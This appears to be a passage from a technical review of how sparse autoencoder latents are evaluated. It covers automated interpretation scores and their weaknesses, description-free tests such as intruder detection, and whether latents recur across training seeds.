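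That test worked because the description was specific enough to refute, which would have been much harder with "informal English". A good description implies which inputs should activate the latent and which similar ones should not. Another latent in *SAGE* was described as "multithreading synchronization". It was active on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. This pattern is more informative than the original label.

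A description can also be wrong about the kind of thing a latent responds to. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent described as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that description did not activate it, because it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

People who look up a latent's description instead of inspecting the latent may be unable to notice such errors. In *Follow the Features* (2026), a method for choosing training data identified four latents as the most important. Neuronpedia had no stored activations for three of them, which left nothing to check a description against. The fourth was most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match its description.

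### A mixed unit that looks pure

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the standard warning against reading only the strongest activations. It studied neurons in the language model BERT rather than SAE latents, but the risk is the same. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it described events on a particular date, such as 15 September 1940, and the sentences from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested that the neuron had a single clear meaning.

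Pooling the texts would often not have helped. The ranges of a neuron's ten strongest activations in two collections of text overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would come entirely from one collection and seem to show a single pattern just as consistently. The other collection's pattern would appear only among the weaker activations.

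A pattern in the top examples is also poor evidence that a unit means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions in activation space, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

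### Automated interpretation as an algorithm

OpenAI researchers introduced the automated version in 2023, for neurons. One language model writes a description from examples, and a second call to a language model tests whether the description predicts the unit's activity on new inputs. The result is the automated interpretation score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the steps that SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, uses for each latent:

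1. Run text through the model and the SAE and cut out windows of 21 tokens. A window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in it.
2. Give a language model 15 windows with the active tokens in brackets. Ten are the strongest examples, and five come from a random draw that favours stronger activity. The model returns a short description.
3. Give the judge, also a language model, this description and 14 new windows without brackets, in random order. Two are strong examples, two come from the weighted draw and ten are random. The judge lists the windows on which it expects the latent to be active.
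4. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge got right.

If none of the ten random windows activates the latent, a judge that always answers "none" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A score of 0.75 is therefore barely better than what a judge could get without a description.

Other versions change the prediction task. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent activates anywhere in a text, as in SAEBench. In fuzzing, it is given a text with some tokens marked and predicts whether they fit the description.

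### The precision and recall of a description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as a prediction of when a unit is active. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description. A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Their example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures of animals, three of which show pets. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because the neuron is also active on the one picture of a cat.

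Most automated scores use a test set with far more active inputs than one would meet in ordinary text, and this hides low precision. Suppose that a latent is active on every window with "can't", which is 1,000 out of a million, and that 10,000 windows contain some contraction with "n't". Half of the windows with "can't" are questions. A judge that applies each description without error would produce these scores:

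| Description | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any contraction with "n't" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.18 |
| "can't" in a question | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active windows and the accuracy on inactive ones, so it equals accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the broad description predicts activity, it is wrong nine times out of ten. But its 9,000 errors make up less than 1% of the 999,000 inactive windows, so a sample of 100 inactive windows will contain about one of them. A sample of ten random windows, as in SAEBench, has only a 9% chance of containing any.

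Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures give lower scores to descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. For units with a known correct concept, they imitated a broad description by randomly adding false labels until the concept covered twice as many inputs, and a narrow one by randomly deleting half of the correct labels. A measure passed if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in both tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. When false labels were added, balanced accuracy dropped for just 54% of units. Correlation dropped for 99.9% when the inputs were representative, but for only 60% when half of the inputs came from the most activating ones, which resembles the sampling in OpenAI's original simulation method.

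One could instead ask a language model to write inputs that fit the description and see whether they activate the latent. That catches broad descriptions, as with "can't", but it can't catch narrow ones, because the new inputs cover only what the description mentions. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use several scores. Clarity compares the unit's activity on texts written from the description with its activity on random texts. Purity measures whether the natural texts that activate the unit most strongly fit the description. (Puri and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so what they call precision corresponds to recall in the table above.)

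A unit can score high on one measure and low on the other. One unit responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt", which gave it low clarity and high purity. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can have high clarity and low purity if its description covers only the main one. Among neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many with high simulation scores had low purity, and the top 10% by simulation score had lower purity than the rest of the sample. So a description can get a high simulation score even if it omits part of what a polysemantic unit does.

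### Scoring without a description

A low automated interpretation score may mean that a latent is hard to understand or just that its description is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by testing latents without descriptions. Its main test is intruder detection. An evaluator sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and an intruder that activates only other latents, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The active tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The four texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activity range, so the test can also be run on weak activations alone.

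Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Their average accuracy was 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same task had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores. The humans mostly did better than Claude, so Claude's success probably doesn't depend on patterns that people can't see.

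Most latents in this sample thus respond to something recognizable, but they aren't necessarily monosemantic. Suppose that a latent responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and that an ideal evaluator sees four random examples and an intruder. If all four examples show the same concept, or two show each, the intruder is the only text that doesn't share a concept with another, so the evaluator can identify it. If the examples split three to one, which happens half the time, two texts have no match and the evaluator has to guess between them. The expected accuracy for this evenly mixed latent is therefore 75%, which is above the human average in the experiment.

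In a variant of the task, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If latents were monosemantic and binary (simply on or off), strong and weak examples would look alike and the evaluator could only guess. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. With four of the weakest and one of the strongest, it did so about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both binary and monosemantic. The difference between the two results also doesn't fit latents that measure a single quality by degree, since both versions should then be about equally hard.

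They also tried a method that takes less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether a new active text is closer to other active texts than to inactive ones. Its scores were mostly close to chance and correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. The embedding model summarises the whole text and probably misses the token that matters.

Intruder detection tests only whether the texts that activate a latent belong together, not whether the latent misses other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, ask it for ten more like them, and measure how many of the new texts activate the latent. They leave out descriptions here too. In early trials, adding one to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently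 because the descriptions were too general.

The test covered 2,061 latents from a million-latent SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to be the reason, because in a blind check people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples. But the 2,061 latents came from a random sample of 10,000, after filtering out rare latents and those that often stopped activating when the text was cut short, so the share of high-scoring latents that respond this poorly could be quite different across the whole SAE.

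### The monosemanticity score for images

With images, a program can measure directly how similar the inputs to a latent are. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this with DINOv2, an image model separate from the one under study. It turns every image into a vector, and *s*<sub>nm</sub> is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images *n* and *m*. The latent's activity is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives a value *ã*<sub>n</sub> for each image. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how active the latent is on both images:

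$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put any latent that is active on few images close to zero, so the reported scores near 1 make sense only with the sum of the weights.)

Suppose a latent has activity 1 on two pictures of parrots, which have a similarity of 0.9, and activity 0.5 on a picture of a ruler, which has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot. The pair of parrots has weight 1 and contributes 0.9, while each of the two pairs with the ruler has weight 0.5 and contributes 0.05. Dividing the sum of the contributions by the total weight gives a score of 1.0 / 2 = 0.5. If the activity on the ruler is only 0.1, the score rises to 0.77. Weak responses to unrelated inputs therefore lower the score only slightly, unless there are many.

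Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement in 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three people agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. So the score can separate clearly different latents but not rank similar ones. The study also tested the score only on the strongest activations, which can make a mixed latent look pure.

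In the vision model CLIP, the best original neuron in each tested layer scored 0.01. The best latents of SAEs with no more latents than the layer has neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Part of this gap may come from the rescaling. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most images, so only the images that activate it count toward its score. A neuron takes positive and negative values, and after rescaling even an average image has a sizeable weight, so the neuron's score will be close to the similarity of random images no matter what its top images show.

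The best latent in the widest SAEs scored 1.00. However, the best of many latents tends to score higher by chance, and a latent active on only two nearly identical photos also scores near 1. Across all latents, scores rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer and then fell.

The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. A latent for stripes may be active on zebras, shirts and road crossings, and will score low if DINOv2 places these far apart. The score measures something close to disentanglement but does not measure compactness, because each latent gets its score separately and ten latents that all respond to koalas can each score high.

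### What else moves a score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much automated scores change when the latent stays the same. They scored SAE latents of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and slightly negative ones mean that repeated scores for a latent agree no better than chance. The first number in each cell is for Pythia, the second for Apertus.

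| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a description barely changes the scores, except in fuzzing, but drawing different examples from the same texts changes them greatly. The ten best latents by simulation or detection on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Picking the most interpretable latents from a single run therefore mostly picks noise. Disagreement between different text collections is less worrying, because a latent for programming terms *should* score differently on Wikipedia, but the scores were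 also unstable between two collections of general web text.

In simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Some comparisons between SAEs are still meaningful, because noise in single latents partly averages out. Across four text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, so simulation scores from papers that used different texts are hardly comparable. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several draws and reporting how well the results agree.

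The test items can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for latents of GPT-2 small. Texts that didn't activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while those that did had 1.9. A rule that used neither the text nor the description, and only checked whether the number of marks matched the count used for inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same items. This rule needed the inactive-text count in advance, but another that used only the marks in each run still beat the judges on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844.

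The judges don't seem to have exploited this. When Chen gave active and inactive texts matching marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also doesn't find that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But a score such as 0.84 isn't evidence of a good description when a rule that never reads the description can score higher. Shuffling the descriptions is a more informative check. On windows cut from ordinary text at random positions, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.33 with the true activity when it had the right description and 0.01 when it had a shuffled one.

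Even a description that passes this check may reflect the texts more than the model. Chen notes that other researchers found SAEs score similarly whether the transformers they are trained on have random or learned weights.

### How far raters and judges agree

People agree fairly well on whether a latent is interpretable. For 40 latents, the intruder scores of two human raters had a correlation of 0.87, though with only three to five questions per latent. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one rater and 0.69 with the other. But agreement doesn't prove that a pattern exists. Annotators in the BERT study disagreed on whether there was a pattern for 8% of neurons and 18% of random directions, so they mostly agreed even on directions that nobody had reason to think meaningful.

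The most common figure for judges is the share of their answers that match a human's. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human raters 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. A match rate can be much higher than the correlation simply because most answers are the same. Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o rate whether a concept was absent, partly present or clearly present in about 288,000 cases. It answered "absent" in 85% of them, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have matched GPT-4o 85% of the time.

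GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model that researchers often use as a judge, gave the same rating as GPT-4o in 93% of the "absent" cases and 79% of the "clearly present" ones, but in only 45% of the "partly present" ones. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement more than accuracy. The two models disagree most on the borderline cases, which determine how broad a description should be. But if a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, even a judge that wrongly reports it in only 1% of the texts where it is absent will produce about ten false reports for every true one, so any failure rate based on such a judge needs correcting for its errors.

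## Comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The reliability of an automated interpretation score depends on its judge. One can test an SAE without a judge or labels by training it again from a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights, and checking whether the same latents appear. Latents that reflect something in the model, rather than an accident of the starting weights, should appear in both runs.

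### Where the approach began

The approach began with variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a handful of latents and rebuild it from them. How cleanly a VAE separates factors such as size and colour depends on its settings and random seed. Without labels, nobody could tell which of many trained VAEs separated the factors best. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed choosing the VAEs whose latents are most similar to those of the others. They assume that VAEs that separate the factors learn similar latents, while VAEs that mix the factors do so in different ways.

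For the first half of the assumption, Duan and colleagues rely on a theoretical result by Rolinek and colleagues, which shows that standard VAEs favor some rotations of the factors over others. Training pushes the decoder to separate factors by how much each one changes the image, so successful runs should find the same factors apart from order and sign. This addresses an apparent conflict with Locatello's theorem, which allows infinitely many rotated sets of factors. The second half has less support, mainly a few experiments in which networks trained on the same task developed different internal representations.

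The method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

1. Train VAEs with several different settings, using many seeds for each setting.
2. For each VAE, draw some others with the same settings but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure how similar every latent of one VAE is to every latent of the other across the dataset, and turn these similarities into one score.
4. Give each VAE the median of its pair scores.

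For the third step, let *R*<sub>ab</sub> be the absolute similarity between latent *a* of the first VAE and latent *b* of the second, such as their correlation over all images. (Weights from a regression worked slightly better in practice.) The score for the pair is

$$\mathrm{UDR} = \frac{1}{d_1 + d_2}\left[\sum_b \frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right]$$

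The outer sums cover only informative latents, which are those whose values depend on the image. The two VAEs have *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> such latents. Each term is large if a latent closely matches one latent in the other VAE and no others.

Suppose two VAEs both have one latent for size and one for brightness. Every row and column of *R* then contains a single 1, and the score is 1. If the second VAE instead has the two 45-degree mixtures from the rotation example, all four correlations are 0.71. Each term becomes 0.5 / 1.41, and the score drops to 0.35. But if both VAEs learn the *same* mixtures, the score is 1 again. UDR therefore works only if mixed representations differ between runs.

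### How well agreement tracked the truth

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 VAEs. These covered six designs with six settings each, and 50 seeds per setting on each of three image datasets. Two of the datasets came with the true factors, so they could compare UDR with four measures that use labels, including DCI disentanglement. UDR's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with theirs, compared with only 0.67 among the four measures themselves. UDR gave usable rankings with as few as five comparisons per VAE.

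UDR has one advantage over measures based on labels. Hue and saturation describe colour just as well as amounts of red, green and blue, but a label-based measure gives a VAE a lower score if it learns the description the labellers did not use. UDR gives a high score to whichever description the runs agree on.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has gaps. It can't identify a single good VAE among bad ones, because a VAE's score depends on the others it is compared with. It doesn't penalise a VAE for leaving out factors, and VAEs that learn only some of the factors often score higher than those that learn all of them.

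Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, showed how serious this second gap can be. They trained VAEs while repeatedly adjusting the settings to raise UDR. In one case UDR reached 0.899, but DCI disentanglement was only 0.210. The VAEs had consistently learned the few factors that change the image most and ignored the rest, so high agreement did not show that they covered all the factors. Further training did not add any, so Estermann and colleagues removed the variation due to the learned factors from the dataset and trained again to find the next ones.

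### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 12 in another. To compare two SAEs, researchers usually take the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one and every decoder direction in the other, then decide which latents count as matched. Suppose that SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

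| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in A with its most similar latent in B, even if that latent is already paired with another. With a threshold of 0.7, all three latents in A have a match, because A1 and A2 can both be paired with B1. The result depends on the direction of matching. Only two of the three latents in B have a match in A, because B2's highest similarity to any latent in A is 0.30.

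One-to-one matching finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The similarity between A2 and B2 is only 0.30, so two of the three pairs pass the threshold. The mean similarity of the pairs is 0.72. Agreement between the same two SAEs is therefore 100%, 67% or 0.72, depending on which measure is reported.

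In real SAEs, the choice between the two kinds of matching seems to make little difference to the results, because few latents share the same best match. It does affect how much time and memory the matching takes. The research group EleutherAI, which published an early write-up of its experiments with seeds, needed eight hours and over 300 GB of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on SAEs with 131,072 latents.

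With more than two SAEs, one can estimate a reappearance probability for each latent. One SAE serves as the anchor, and the estimate for a latent is the share of the *N* other SAEs that contain a match for it:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub><sup>(0)</sup> is the decoder direction of latent *i* in the anchor, and *e*<sub>j</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the decoder direction of latent *j* in SAE *k*. If A2 has a match in 30 of 40 other SAEs, its estimated reappearance probability is 0.75.

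### How many latents two SAEs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

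Only 42% of latents met this criterion. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, where both authors work, reported 53% for the same layer and number of latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained from different seeds, shared 30% of their latents.

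Overlap was lower for SAEs with more latents or more *active* latents per input, and higher for SAEs trained longer. ReLU SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs. In the version published in 2026, Paulo and Belrose suggest that this may be because the TopK function jumps when one latent displaces another, which increases the number of solutions where training can get stuck.

Latents found in more SAEs had higher automated interpretation scores on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and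 Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

They also warn that SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, may agree partly because of their common starting weights. Google DeepMind told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

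Comparing two seeds shows only whether a latent has a counterpart. To measure how often each latent returns, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and all were trained on a billion tokens in the same order. They matched decoder directions many-to-one with a threshold of 0.7 and found a mean reappearance probability of about 0.75. One-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matches.

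A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Of the latents, 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first but was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The design of the SAE made a large difference, as these results for the same layer and number of latents show:

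| SAE design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE also reconstructs the activations worst. This makes it hard to rank the designs by stability alone, because a dictionary can become more stable by leaving out whatever is hard to learn consistently across seeds.

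As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents was far lower than with the trained GPT-2, but many latents still received descriptions with high detection scores. Measuring stability across seeds therefore revealed a failure that automated interpretation would have missed.

### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Among latents with reasonably good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tor" or "wr", while typical stable ones responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose,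 or to words for storage containers. GPT-5 distinguished unstable from stable latents with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group matters by setting randomly chosen latents to zero and checking how much worse the reconstruction became. They removed four times as many latents in the unstable condition as in the stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Judging by the averages, this more than made up for the difference, since four unstable latents are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it much more. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the altered reconstruction replaced the original activations.

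Unstable latents usually matter less than stable ones, even when they are active. But this result is an average over random groups and ordinary text, so a few unstable latents could still matter a lot in unusual situations. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour can't dismiss a latent just because it is unstable.

A further experiment suggests that unstable latents contribute something. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had a slightly higher automated interpretation score (0.850 against 0.818). During that training, however, some of its latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which would be hard to explain if those directions were just noise.

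### Subspaces that recur although their latents do not

A latent from one SAE can be missing from an SAE trained with another seed for two reasons. The second SAE may have nothing in that part of activation space, or it may cover the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested for the second case by grouping each SAE's unstable latents and finding the main dimensions along which their decoder directions vary. One SAE's main dimensions captured the unstable directions of an SAE from another seed almost as well as that SAE's own main dimensions did. This suggests that the unstable latents cover largely the same part of activation space across seeds, even though the individual latents change.

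This region is smaller than the one stable latents occupy. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions spread over, was 59% to 65% of the total, compared with about 80% for stable latents. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is still more than 450.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a synthetic test that this kind of ambiguity is enough to cause instability. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, with reappearance probabilities near 1, but the probability for the features in the plane was about 0.25. This doesn't prove that unstable latents in GPT-2 arise the same way, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it does.

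### Why the two overlap figures differ

A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 means that, on average, 75% of one SAE's latents have a match in a second SAE. The 42% that Paulo and Belrose report is the same kind of number, so the difference between the two needs an explanation.

Part of the difference comes from the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to agree. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule. The effect is probably much smaller for Pythia-160M, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

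The SAEs differ too. Paulo and Belrose's have twice as many latents, which lowers overlap, and reconstruct the output of a feedforward layer. Gerasimov and colleagues use a different model and its residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. We can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains. A percentage of shared latents therefore means little without the matching rule, the threshold, and the size and design of the SAE.

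### More training data changes the latents but not the usual scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much text an SAE needs. They trained SAEs of four designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens. Most other standard scores, including automated interpretation, did not consistently improve with more data.

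The latents themselves kept changing. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" is the share of latents that the encoder and decoder matchings pair with the same latent in the reference SAE, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

| SAE design | Tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
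| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Two SAEs can get similar scores on a standard benchmark even when most of their latents differ. An SAE trained on little data may be good enough for reconstructing activations but not for claims about what a particular latent represents.

This experiment compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not from different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would be extremely unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from the common start, and SAEs from different seeds might agree less. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens, which would show how high the shared percentage can get.

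### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict from one SAE which of its latents would reappear with other seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from three seeds. They labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and excluded the rest. They trained a simple classifier to predict this label from six statistics that can be computed from one SAE, such as how often and how strongly the latent is active.

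With 64 active latents per token, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, which is the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Activation frequency alone gave 0.610. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, with an AUROC of 0.816. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same SAE, and latents in more crowded regions were more likely to be stable.

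Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. A crowded latent could also pass the threshold simply because the other SAE has many directions nearby, so they checked when the matched latents are active. The activity of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match showed almost no correlation. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there appear to be real.

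This is consistent with the finding that unstable latents share a subspace, because directions can spread out over several hundred dimensions without any having close neighbours.

The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, where its AUROC was at most 0.012 below that of a classifier trained on the target model. On GPT-2 small it reached 0.772 against 0.823, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to fit GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than chance. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one. So the method can help decide which latents to examine first, but checking it on a new kind of model or SAE still requires at least one set of runs with several seeds.

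### The case for consistency as a main criterion

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If each run produces different latents, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers must describe the latents again for every new SAE. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge through a latent also assume that the latent is well defined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also recommends reporting stability across seeds.

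As a measure, Song and colleagues propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient. It works like the MCC, except that the decoder directions *a'*<sub>j</sub> of a second SAE take the place of the labelled concepts:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

They report 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, and take this as evidence against the pessimistic reading of Paulo and Belrose. But 0.80 is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. It is also close to a best case, because they chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency.

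Similarity varied widely around the average. The rarest latents had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. Matched latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated, from 1 to 10, how alike the descriptions of each matched pair were. Pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

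Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite. One likely reason is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE were hardly ever active. Such latents match poorly and lower an average that gives every latent equal weight.

They also accept the objection that an SAE can be useful without being repeatable when it is used for exploration, but not when it is used to support claims about causes or safety. This seems right, since a latent that vanishes when someone changes the seed is a poor basis for a claim about how a model works. But it's much less clear that reappearing under a new seed makes a latent a good basis for such a claim.

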